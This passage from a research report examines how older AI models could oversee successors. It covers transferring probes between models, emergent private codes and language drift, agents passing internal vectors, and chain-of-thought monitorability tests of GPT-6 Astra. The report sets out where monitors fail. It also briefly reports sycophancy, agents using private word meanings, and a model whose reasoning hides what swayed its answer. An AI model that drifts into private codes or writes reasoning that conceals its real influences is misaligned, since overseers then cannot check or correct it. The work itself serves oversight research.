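| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
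| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes keep at least 85% of performance above chance. That figure is an average within each group of tasks, and the lowest average, 85.0%, is for safety monitoring. Results on individual tasks can be much lower, as they are on TruthfulQA.

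The figures also depend on having several old models to choose from. Bakker and Louizos tested each candidate probe on the other old models, where they had labels, and moved the one that did best. Without this selection, which a developer with only one older model could not make, the mathematics probes averaged 0.752, or 79% of the possible advantage. The losses were larger when Bakker and Louizos limited false alarms to 10%, and a detector that reads millions of records needs a much stricter limit than that.

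#### Where transfer failed

The poor TruthfulQA result came mainly from one target model, Llama-3.2-3B. A probe trained on that model worked well on it, but probes trained on the other five were near chance. Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate of the six models on TruthfulQA, and across the question datasets, probes tended to transfer less well to models that were worse at the task.

On MMLU, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 when applied to one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model itself. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance. This pattern is mildly encouraging for oversight, where the target is normally the stronger model.

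Probes can still fail when moved to a strong target model. On mathematics, probes moved to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reached only 0.52 to 0.53, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. The model's activations therefore contained information that the moved probes did not detect. GPT-OSS-20B was the only model in that test that sends each token through just part of its network, which may have contributed to the failure. Results on the question datasets were excellent for the same model, so a developer could not have predicted the failure from them and would have needed some labelled solutions from GPT-OSS-20B itself.

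### Translating the probe

A developer can also translate the old probe into the successor's coordinates. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models, subtracted each model's average activations, and found the rotation R that brought the two sets of activations closest together. If the old probe has weights w, the translated probe has weights w′ = Rw. A version of the method works when the two models' activations have different lengths.

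They tested all 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families. When the label depended only on the input, such as whether a prompt was unsafe, the best probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance performance of probes trained on the target model. On TruthfulQA, they kept 86%. Across four tasks, the rotations beat the all-layer version of relative representations by 0.11 AUROC with one kind of probe and 0.19 with another. The size of that advantage may depend on the choice of anchors. Bakker and Louizos took anchors from the task's own data, while Alpman and Altun's main experiments used general sentences from a reading dataset.

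Maps more flexible than a rotation matched the sentences better but produced worse detectors, even with 20,000 sentences. In ordinary text, 97.3% of the variation in activations lay in the strongest quarter of directions. A map fitted only to minimise error on such text can therefore shrink the weaker directions without adding much error, and one common method compressed the weakest quarter about seven times as much as the strongest. But almost 40% of the maths probe's weight lay outside the strongest quarter. A rotation preserves lengths, so it kept the signals in those weaker directions.

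A probe's accuracy on the old model can also be a poor guide to its accuracy on the new one. For one kind of probe on TruthfulQA, more training data raised AUROC on the old model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it on the new model from 0.72 to 0.62, because the probe had learned details specific to the old model. The probes that transferred best used the direction from the average activation of one class to the average activation of the other.

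The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. When Alpman and Altun set the threshold to give 5% false alarms on one kind of harmless prompt, it gave 31% on another. When they calibrated it on suitable harmless prompts, the translated probes caught 81% of unsafe requests at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 86% for probes trained on the target model.

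A developer could translate a probe step by step through several generations, but errors may build up. Two-step chains typically kept more than 95% of the performance of a direct translation, while the worst kept only 47%. Averaging translated probes from several model families worked better than using a single source, and closed roughly 40% of the remaining gap on tasks that had one.

*Model stitching*, a related technique, learns a map between the internals of two networks. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes built on a few autoencoder features transferred reasonably well from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter one, but did badly on tasks that involved code or identifying languages. Retraining the probes on the same features fixed this, so the larger model had the information they needed.

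#### When a fresh probe is better

The translated probes did about as well as fresh probes trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples, depending on the task. This makes translation less attractive than it looks from the percentages, because people can label 57 examples in an afternoon. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are available. Duan's results support this, since fresh probes typically recovered about 98% of the performance that stale ones had lost. For most purposes, a developer should keep the labelled examples from each generation and run them through the next model to train fresh probes. Translation is more useful if the examples are private, deleted or very rare.

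Misbehaviour by the successor is the hardest case, because the right label depends on what the successor does. Alpman and Altun tested this with *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, using probes to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. After transfer, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 with one kind of probe, and from 0.78 to 0.71 with the kind that transferred best.

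This was partly because the models gave in on different questions. Their agreement was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. An old probe may correctly identify a situation in which the old model would have given in, and still be wrong about the new one. In one subset of prompts, this disagreement accounted for nearly all of the loss with the better kind of probe. Across all prompts, it accounted for about a third, and the rest came from the translated direction fitting badly. The very high success rates for unsafe prompts are therefore a poor guide to how well an old detector would catch a deceptive newer model.

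### Whether capable models converge

These methods could work between unrelated models because such models tend to organise information in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea in 2024, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to Bakker and Louizos's summary, it holds that more capable models increasingly converge on a common geometry, in which the same examples are close together or far apart. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances, since on this view models that learn from different data are learning about the same world.

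The hypothesis concerns the distances between examples, so it doesn't imply that an old probe will work unchanged. Two models could have identical distances and still differ by a rotation, as in the table of angles above. If the hypothesis is true, relative representations and fitted rotations should work better as models improve.

Bakker and Louizos found some direct evidence of shared geometry. They hid which anchor was which and tried to match the anchors between models using only the distances among them. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance.

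Alpman and Altun also found that the models they tested had not fully converged. They compared translated probe directions with the target model's own, after correcting for noise in the probes and for directions that the 600 sentences didn't cover. The four tasks scored between 0.21 and 0.63, where 1 would mean complete agreement. The models agreed most on directions along which activations vary a lot, and less on the lower-variance directions that some probes need.

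Successful transfer is also weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because many directions can separate the same two groups. On maths problems, the translated and native probes pointed in very different directions, with a cosine of 0.13 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle), but the translated probes kept about 95% of the above-chance performance. A failure to find matching features doesn't prove that two models differ, because even autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features from different random starting points, according to work by Paulo and Belrose (2025) that Gupte and colleagues cite.

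Even if the hypothesis is right, it describes how capable models come to resemble each other, and an overseer is usually less capable than the model it oversees. The two may differ most on subjects that only the newer model has mastered.

### Concepts the older model lacks

All of the experiments above concern properties that the older model could already represent, such as whether a prompt is harmful or an answer is correct. They don't show what happens with a concept that only the successor has, but the mathematics puts some limits on what can happen.

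A translated probe can use only what the old probe used. If the successor's activations have more dimensions than the old model's, a rotation places the old directions inside the larger space and leaves out the remaining ones. If a new concept lies entirely in one of the omitted directions, two inputs that differ only in that concept will get the same score, whatever the old probe's weights were.

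Relative representations behave a little differently. For example, an old model might have two dimensions, anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an input at (1, 0), whose angles to the anchors are 0 and 90 degrees. The successor adds a third dimension for a new concept. The anchors don't involve that concept, so they become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The input does involve it and becomes (1, 0, 1), so its angles are now 45 and 90 degrees. No input to the old model could have produced that pair, because in two dimensions anything at 90 degrees to the second anchor is at 0 or 180 degrees to the first.

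The developer could treat such impossible combinations as a warning that the successor is representing something new, but couldn't tell from the angles what it was. With hundreds of anchors and real data, it would also be hard to tell a new concept from noise or from an unusual but harmless input. The old probe would still produce a score, which might be meaningless.

*Crosscoders* offer a way to look for new concepts directly. They are a form of sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models at once. The two models read the same text, and the crosscoder rebuilds both sets of activations from the same list of features:

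a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

a′ ≈ f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + …

Here f₁ is how active the first feature is, and d₁ and d′₁ are the patterns it contributes to the old model and the successor. If both patterns are substantial, the models share the feature. If d₁ is close to zero and d′₁ isn't, the feature seems to be new in the successor. This gives a crosscoder an advantage over a fitted map, which can only find counterparts of what the old model had.

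Tsatsos describes work by Minder and colleagues (2025) that used crosscoders to compare base models with their chat versions. According to the paper's title, they had to overcome artifacts caused by the requirement that few features be active at once, so a feature that looks new could be an artifact and needs checking. A crosscoder also has to be trained on the successor's activations, so a developer can't prepare one in advance, and it will have no feature for a concept that never comes up in its training text.

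Once a crosscoder has found a feature that seems new, someone still has to work out what it means, usually by collecting passages in which the feature is active and looking for what they have in common. An older model could do much of that reading, then label examples for a new probe on the successor. This would work for concepts that the older model can recognise in text once someone points them out. If the feature tracks a mathematical idea that the older model can't follow, it may not find anything the passages have in common.

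## What invented languages show about diverging conventions

Two models that share all the same concepts can still misunderstand each other if they use different signals for them. Researchers in the field of *emergent communication* study this by training agents, usually small neural networks, to solve tasks together and then examining the signalling systems the agents invent.

### The signalling game

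*Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) traces the field's best-known task to the philosopher David Lewis, who described it in 1969. A sender sees an object and sends a symbol to a receiver, which has to identify the object from the symbol alone. Both get a reward if the receiver succeeds. The symbols mean nothing at first, so the pair has to settle on a code by trial and error.

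With four objects and four symbols, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to give each object its own symbol. Any of these codes works perfectly if both partners use it. Suppose the sender has to work with a receiver from another perfectly trained pair, which was equally likely to have settled on any of the 24 codes.

| Objects the new receiver gets right | Number of codes |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
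| 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 9 |

The average is (4 × 1 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 8) / 24 = 1 object out of four, which is no better than guessing.

The original pair's perfect score gives no warning of this. Let s(x) be the symbol for object x and r the receiver's rule for turning symbols back into objects. If researchers shuffle the sender's symbols with any permutation π and have the receiver undo the shuffle, then

r(π⁻¹(π(s(x)))) = r(s(x))

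so the receiver still identifies every object and the score stays the same. The reward gives the pair no reason to prefer a code that an outsider would understand. Rotated activations break an old probe for much the same reason, since a network can work equally well in many coordinate systems.

### Partners trained separately

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one, and they score only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Agents from different pairs have usually settled on different levers, so they average 1/9, or about 0.11, when they play together. They could score 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, which is the only one that stands out, but agents trained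 in the ordinary way avoid it because it is worth less.

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game separately for each agent. An agent then can't rely on its partner to make the same arbitrary choice, so it learns to pull the 0.9 lever.

They also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players try to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints about colour or rank. Agents that train together often give these hints private meanings. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), the hint "blue" tells a partner to play the first card from the left.

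Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, using different random starting points and network designs, and had them play with their own training partners and with one another.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
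| Other-play, plus the same predictions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods score almost the same in the first column and very differently in the second. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read the hint as "play your second card".

The agents coordinated less well with people than with other agents. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading agent trained in the standard way. The standard agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents that differed from it only in their random starting points. Mutual understanding between closely related models is therefore weak evidence that anyone else can follow them.

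Other-play also leaves some private conventions in place. In Hanabi, it shuffles the colours, which removes any code that depends on specific colours, but one agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Researchers must specify in advance which parts are interchangeable, which is easy for card colours but not for the words of a language.

### Adapting too closely to one partner

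Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, proved that the training loss in a signalling game has two parts:

loss = H(X | M) + average KL(best reading, receiver's reading)

The first part, the *information loss*, is the uncertainty about the object X that would remain after the best possible reading of the message M. If a sender uses one symbol for two of four objects, even an ideal receiver has to guess half the time, and the information loss is 0.5 bits. The second part, the *co-adaptation loss*, measures how far the actual receiver is from that ideal. With a receiver from another pair, the information loss can be zero while the co-adaptation loss is very large, because the messages contain everything needed to identify the object but the receiver can't use it.

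In the main experiment, objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, which makes a million possible objects, and the agents trained on 4,000 of them. The information loss fell almost to zero on both training objects and new ones. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones, so the agents had learned to communicate about particular objects without agreeing on a general code.

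Rita and colleagues then trained a fresh listener on the sender's messages and tested it on new objects. The listener got 58% of the attributes right when the sender had learned with one continuously trained receiver. It got 95% right when the researchers had replaced the receiver after every update to the sender and stopped training each replacement before it overfitted. Ordinary methods of limiting overfitting achieved up to 87% with much less computation.

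An older model that studies examples of its successor's messages is in a position similar to the fresh listener's. How well it can learn to read them depends partly on whom the successor wrote for during training.

### Drifting away from English

Agents that start with human language can lose it if training rewards only task success, which is called *language drift*. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) studied this with a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one. It compared several ways of training the speaker, and tested each speaker with its own partner, with people, and with a frozen listener that had learned from human-written captions.

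| How the speaker learned | Own partner | Frozen listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented its own code | 0.98 | not tested | 0.50 |
| Imitated human captions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Imitated captions, then trained on reward | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Did both at once, mostly for reward | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Used reward only to choose among generated captions | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The speaker's own partner understood the invented code almost perfectly, but people scored exactly what they would have by guessing. Reward training also made two of the caption-trained speakers easier for their partners to understand but harder for people. This didn't happen with the last speaker because its caption model stayed frozen. That model proposed 20 captions, and reward training affected only which one the speaker sent.

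Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift:

- **Structural drift** damages grammar and fluency. One speaker produced "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the word. A language model detects this easily because it gives such text a very low probability.
- **Semantic drift** changes what words refer to. One speaker began using "tree" for the ground. A model that sees both the picture and the message can often detect the mismatch.
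- **Pragmatic drift** changes what a listener is meant to conclude, and it can happen even when the message is fluent and true. One speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. People could only guess, but the speaker's partner chose correctly because the pair had attached some further meaning to the sentence.

To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers let a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was accurate and in good English. When training changed only the speaker's rule for choosing, its partner scored 0.88 and people scored 0.92. When training could also change how both agents processed images, the partner's score rose to 0.96 and people's fell to 0.88, a divergence that no check on the text alone would have caught.

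The frozen listener predicted people's scores well, which is encouraging for the use of older models as overseers. It was much less accurate once Lazaridou and colleagues used it to supply the reward in training. The speaker that had scored 0.71 with both the frozen listener and people now scored 0.80 with the listener and 0.68 with people. Another speaker, which chose among generated captions in a different way, went from 0.81 with both to 0.93 with the listener and 0.86 with people. Training with the listener's reward made this second speaker's messages clearer to people, but it also made the listener's scores overstate how clear they were.

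### Keeping the language while improving at the task

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried to prevent drift in a translation game. One model translates French into English, and a second translates that English into German. The reward depends only on the German, so the models can turn the English into a private code. Both models first learn from ordinary translations. Training then goes as follows:

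1. Copy the current pair of models, the *students*, to make a pair of *teachers*.
2. Train the teachers together for the German reward. Lu and colleagues used 4,000 steps.
3. Have the French-to-English teacher translate a set of French sentences.
4. Train the French-to-English student to imitate those translations, but only briefly (200 steps).
5. Freeze that student and train the English-to-German student to work with it (300 steps).
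6. Start again from step 1 with the improved students.

The short imitation stage acts as a filter. In 200 steps, the student can learn regular changes that improve the translations, but it has little time to memorise the teacher's oddities. In most rounds, a separate language model rated the student's English as more natural than the teacher's.

The results below use BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches one written by a person.

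| Training | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 |
| First model frozen, second trained | 22.02 | 29.39 |
| Reward only | 27.11 | 14.50 |
| Reward, with some practice on human translations | 27.35 | 29.73 |
| Reward, with much more of that practice | 24.64 | 30.84 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 |

Training on reward alone halved the English score, although Lu and colleagues also report a smaller fall of 10.2 points. Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and kept the English score at its starting level. Practice on human translations worked nearly as well with the right balance, but too much of it held back the German score. The English text also kept its meaning under seeded iterated learning. A separate model that used the text to find the matching picture among 20 succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 21.9% before the game and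 9.7% after training on reward alone.

The method limits drift but doesn't remove its cause. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued training with reward alone, the English score dropped sharply each time. The model also still made mistakes with rare words. For a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, it wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad".

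In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) also found that models trained this way became worse at predicting text written by people. With practice on human text, training could instead collapse at a late stage. The researchers combined the two methods to reduce both problems. A model can therefore keep writing fluently while becoming worse at predicting human writing, so a developer would have to test both abilities.

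### Languages passed down through generations

Seeded iterated learning adapts *iterated learning*, an older idea from the study of how human languages evolve. Each generation learns a language from the previous generation's output and produces examples for the next. *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) explains that each generation sees only part of the language. In the linguist Simon Kirby's 2001 simulation, learners began with random languages and gradually developed *compositional* ones, in which parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning.

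Passing a language on through a limited number of examples favours regular languages. Suppose a language has to describe 27 pictures, which combine three shapes, three colours and three quantities, and each student sees descriptions of only 15. If every picture has its own unrelated word, the student has to make up the other 12, so a word's chance of surviving eight generations is (15/27)⁸, or about 0.9%. A compositional language needs only nine parts, one for each shape, colour and quantity. If each part appears somewhere in the 15 examples, the student can work out all 27 descriptions and pass the language on intact.

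Pressure to be easy to learn favours useless languages even more than useful ones, since the easiest language to learn has one word for everything. In simulations like Kirby's, removing duplicate messages before showing them to the student was enough to prevent this. Another remedy is to make each generation use the language for a task, so that ambiguous messages hurt its performance.

#### Experiments with neural networks

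Neural networks learn some regular languages more easily than others. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (Guo, Ren et al., 2019), agents played a game in which a speaker described a collection of up to five objects of type A and five of type B to a listener. Each new speaker learned from the previous speaker's messages before playing, then wrote examples for the next speaker. The languages became more compositional when the agents received the quantities as separate codes or saw pictures of the objects, but not when they received an unordered list of objects. Guo and colleagues argue that the process favours compositional languages only if listeners can learn them faster than the alternatives, and that this depends on the form of the input.

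The paper reports one run for each type of input. Students saw messages for every possible collection, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of limited examples. If the paper's explanation is right, a code that is simple for a successor might be awkward for an older model that represents the same objects differently.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Word-order biases in deep-agent emergent communication*, studied how a language can change without anyone noticing by training each "child" network to imitate a "parent" that gave directions through a grid. Some of the languages allowed the parts of an instruction in any order, so an instruction with three parts had six possible orders. If a parent uses all six equally and its child uses only one, the child still scores 100%, because the parent might have produced each of its messages. A later network that learned only from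 the child would never see the other five orders. The networks' preferences also differed from people's. For example, they showed little of the human tendency to avoid giving the same information twice. A developer who checked only that each generation's messages could have come from the previous generation could miss this kind of steady change in the language.

Lu and colleagues cite mathematical work which implies that if every generation starts from scratch and learns in an idealised way, the language ends up reflecting the learners' own biases, regardless of where it started. The language is likely to stay close to the original if each student stays close to its teacher and the number of examples grows over time. Lu and colleagues therefore began each round from the previous student.

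#### Eight generations of Llama

In *Searching for Structure* (2024), Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef ran a similar experiment with a large language model, Llama 3 70B. Two copies of the model learned made-up words for 15 of 27 pictures, which they received as text descriptions. The copies used the words in a guessing game and then named all 27 pictures. A new pair learned some of those names, and so on for eight generations. The researchers ran six of these chains. They put the vocabulary in the model's prompt, so its weights never changed.

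In the first generation, the copies' languages developed some structure through communication alone. In the most regular language, "pepi" meant two and "pitite" usually meant three, but it used "wipisu" for three different pictures and had no consistent marker for colour. The copies understood each other about 70% to 75% of the time.

Over the generations, the languages became much easier for the model to reproduce, mostly after the first generation, but the copies didn't get better at understanding each other. The words became more ambiguous, with the share of distinct names falling from 71% to 52%. They also became longer, whereas words in comparable experiments with humans tend to become shorter. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that Llama was under no pressure to keep words short because the whole vocabulary fitted easily in its prompt.

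Six chains is a small sample, and the model always chose its most likely answer, which may have encouraged repetition. The result still shows that a language can become easier for models to learn without becoming more informative. A successor trained on its predecessor's writing might pick up that style quickly, but this wouldn't mean either model was expressing more of what a person needs to know.

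### Translating a private code

If two agents have already developed their own code, an outsider can try to translate it. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) did this in *Translating Neuralese* for agents that exchange lists of numbers. They called these messages "neuralese", a word *AI 2027* used eight years later for a model's internal reasoning. Nobody speaks both English and neuralese, so there are no parallel texts to learn from. Instead, they treat two messages as equivalent if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

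They tested the idea on a game in which two drivers who can't see each other have to cross a junction safely. Suppose that after a certain vector the other car is entering the junction 90% of the time and waiting 10% of the time. When people say "going", the figures are 80% and 20%, and when they say "ok", they are 50% and 50%. The method compares beliefs using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

"going": 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.04

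"ok": 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

It chooses "going", even if people say "ok" more often.

A good match also limits how much reward the listener can lose. If the divergence is at most D and rewards run from 0 to 1, a listener who acts sensibly on the translation loses at most √(2D) of the average reward. For "going" this limit is about 0.27, so the guarantee is loose even for a close translation.

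The method aims for translations that produce accurate beliefs, which can differ from those that produce the right action. Andreas and colleagues imagine a language whose only words for shapes are "few" and "many", referring to the number of sides. The accurate translation of "hexagon" is "many". But in a game where the listener has to respond to the shape's size, "few" might lead the listener to the right action. Someone overseeing the speaker would want the accurate translation.

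In a test on the driving game, a listener had to tell from one message which of two situations the speaker was in, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Agents that shared a code got 85% right. A model of a human listener got 77% right with human messages but only 57% with messages translated from the agents' code. Translation worked much better in simpler games. In one about colours, the listener did slightly better with translated messages than with human ones, apparently because the agents had found a better way to describe colours.

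All of this relied on records of people doing the same task, including more than 2,000 messages from the driving game. The method can choose only among phrases that people have used in that task. No such phrases would exist for work that no person or older model has done.

### Agents that exchange vectors

Most systems of cooperating language models communicate in text, but some researchers now let models pass their internal numbers directly to each other. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys this work up to July 2026. Text is readable, and any model can use it, but writing it takes time and can leave out the sender's uncertainty and alternatives.

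Many of these methods use the *key-value cache*. As a language model reads, each layer stores some numbers for every token so that the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again. Normally only that model uses the cache, but a second agent can take it over and continue as if it had read the text and done the work itself. If a model had 32 layers and each stored 2,000 numbers per token, it would pass on 64,000 numbers for every token, whereas text conveys only which token the model chose.

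The system in *Agent Primitives* (2026) hands over from one agent to another by joining the first agent's cache to the second agent's instructions at every layer and adjusting the markers that record each token's position. The second agent then continues from there. In a longer chain, every agent adds its own cache to the message, so the message grows with the number of agents (*When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, 2026). *KVMARK* (2026) reports that agents exchanging caches have been consistently more accurate than agents exchanging text on tests of mathematics, common sense and coding, without extra training.

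Other methods send less. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) passes on the cache from a single layer. The same paper describes CIPHER, in which an agent sends a weighted average of the vectors for all the words it might have written, instead of choosing one word. *Bridging the Modality Gap in KV-Cache Communication via Visually Conditioned Planning* (2026) notes that some methods mix vectors with text. A reviewer could at least read the text.

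These agents needn't invent a code, because copies of one model already represent things in the same way. The experiments in *Agent Primitives* use only copies of the same model for this reason. An older overseer with a different architecture couldn't load such a message at all, and Liu lists communication between architectures as a subject for future research. Researchers have begun to develop converters, such as C2C, which converts one model's cache for another to use. But the receiving model could perform well even if the converter had lost something an overseer needs to see.

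### How far the analogy holds

Successive language models learn mostly from human text, often much of the same text, so they begin with nearly the same language, unlike two pairs picking at random from 24 codes. An older model will probably understand most of what its successor writes in ordinary English.

Small differences can still add up. If each word in a successor's messages has a 95% chance of keeping its usual meaning, independently of the others, the chance that a 20-word message contains no altered words is about 36% (0.95²⁰). Context would help a reader recover some of the altered meanings, but less so when the message describes something unfamiliar.

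The translation models also started from human text, but their English deteriorated when only the German mattered. These models were tiny by current standards and had one narrow task. Modern language models train on many tasks, including some that require clear writing for people, which should slow the drift. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack had private meanings for words such as "poisoned", so modern models can use English in ways that outsiders misread. The agents may have developed those meanings while working together rather than in training, since agents can agree on a term within a single job.

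The risk seems greatest when copies of a successor train together and their reward depends only on the result. This closely resembles the Hanabi experiments, because each copy's partner changes along with it and the older model takes no part in the conversation. A successor that works alone and writes notes to itself is in a similar position, since only its own understanding of the notes affects its reward.

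Developers could have the older model read the successor's messages during training and reward the successor for those the older model interprets correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues' results suggest that this could keep the messages clearer but would make the older model's scores overstate how well people understood them. A second older model, kept out of training, would give a more independent check.

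Such a check could resemble the tests with separately trained partners. A developer would take messages from tasks with known outcomes, ask both the older model and a copy of the successor what each message implies, and compare their accuracy. If the copy did much better, the successor might be relying on private conventions, or the subject might be too difficult for the older model. To tell these apart, the developer could have people rewrite some of the messages in plain language without adding information. If the older model then scored higher, that would suggest the wording was the problem, provided the rewriters had understood the messages.

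## Reading a successor's written reasoning

Written text is the easiest part of a successor's work for an older model to use, because reading it doesn't require the two models to represent anything the same way. A model two generations old could start reading its successor's chain of thought as soon as the successor finished training.

OpenAI already does this in some of its tests. When it evaluated GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it had the older GPT-5.4 Thinking search Astra's chain of thought for signs that Astra was reasoning about its graders or monitors and not just about the task. OpenAI also gave the older model notes about the tests, such as which system in one hacking exercise was a decoy (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Without those notes, the older model would have had little chance of telling whether Astra had seen through the exercise.

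An overseer can rely on a chain of thought only if the text is understandable and contains the reasoning that matters. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) use a language model to grade these two conditions, which they call *legibility* and *coverage*. A chain of thought is legible if a person could follow the reasoning, and it has full coverage if it includes everything a person would need to arrive at the same answer. A three-line summary of a long calculation can be legible but leave out most of the steps, while ten pages of private shorthand might include every step in a form no one else can read.

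*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) described written reasoning as a promising but imperfect basis for oversight. It warned that this basis might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the concern about fragility.

### How researchers measure monitorability

Grading the text doesn't show whether it would help an overseer catch anything, which is the broader question of monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, defines monitorability as how far people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Emmons and colleagues define it for a particular reader, who must be able to use the chain of thought to determine whether the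 model is taking bad actions. A monitorability score therefore applies to a specific pair of models, the one that writes the reasoning and the one that reads it, and a developer that replaces either has to measure again.

OpenAI's main set of tests comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025). A model does a task, a second model answers a question about what the first one did, and the researchers compare its answer with the truth. The questions come in three forms:

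- **Intervention.** The researchers change something, for instance by adding a hint to the prompt, and ask whether the change affected the answer.
- **Process.** They set a problem that has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs certain theorems, and ask which steps the model took.
- **Outcome property.** They ask about a feature of the result that they can check separately, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

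The usual score is

g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

The score is the share of real cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that catches 90% of real cases and clears 99% of innocent ones scores 0.891. The score is less informative when misbehaviour is rare. If the last monitor cleared 99.9% of innocent cases instead, its score would rise only to 0.899, but its false alarms would fall from about 10,000 to about 1,000 per million records.

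The 2025 results were encouraging. Frontier models were "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable", longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors limited to actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the reasoning. As late as March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

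### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same kind of tests. OpenAI first compared the two models in conditions it calls non-adversarial, meaning that researchers didn't encourage either model to evade the monitor. At most lengths of reasoning, a monitor that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol, as did a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions. A monitor that saw only actions did somewhat better on Astra.

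GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor in all these comparisons, so it read another copy's reasoning when Sol was tested and its successor's reasoning when Astra was tested. The Astra comparison is close to the situation of a developer using an older model as an overseer, but the cause of Astra's lower score is harder to identify because Sol was also the monitor for its own copy. Astra may have written less useful text, or Sol may be better at reading its own style.

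OpenAI's inspection of the records suggests that Astra's lower scores come mainly from the text it wrote. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and it more often wrote almost nothing. With both models set to medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower in almost every test. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap mostly disappeared in several tests, at least for the longer chains.

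Comparing texts of equal length helps explain the decline, but comparing them at equal effort is closer to what an overseer would face in practice, because the overseer can't read a longer explanation that the successor didn't write.

Even when Astra wrote at length, it remained harder to monitor in two tests, one of destructive actions and one where a patient's opinion could sway an answer about health. The researchers' change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. An older model could understand that reasoning fully and still miss the effect of the prompt change.

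The higher scores for monitoring actions compensate only partly. In two tests the improvement was real, because Astra's final answers acknowledged the hint that had influenced them more often than Sol's did. In others, the scores were higher because the monitor made mistakes about Sol, or because Astra was worse than Sol at hiding a leak of confidential data.

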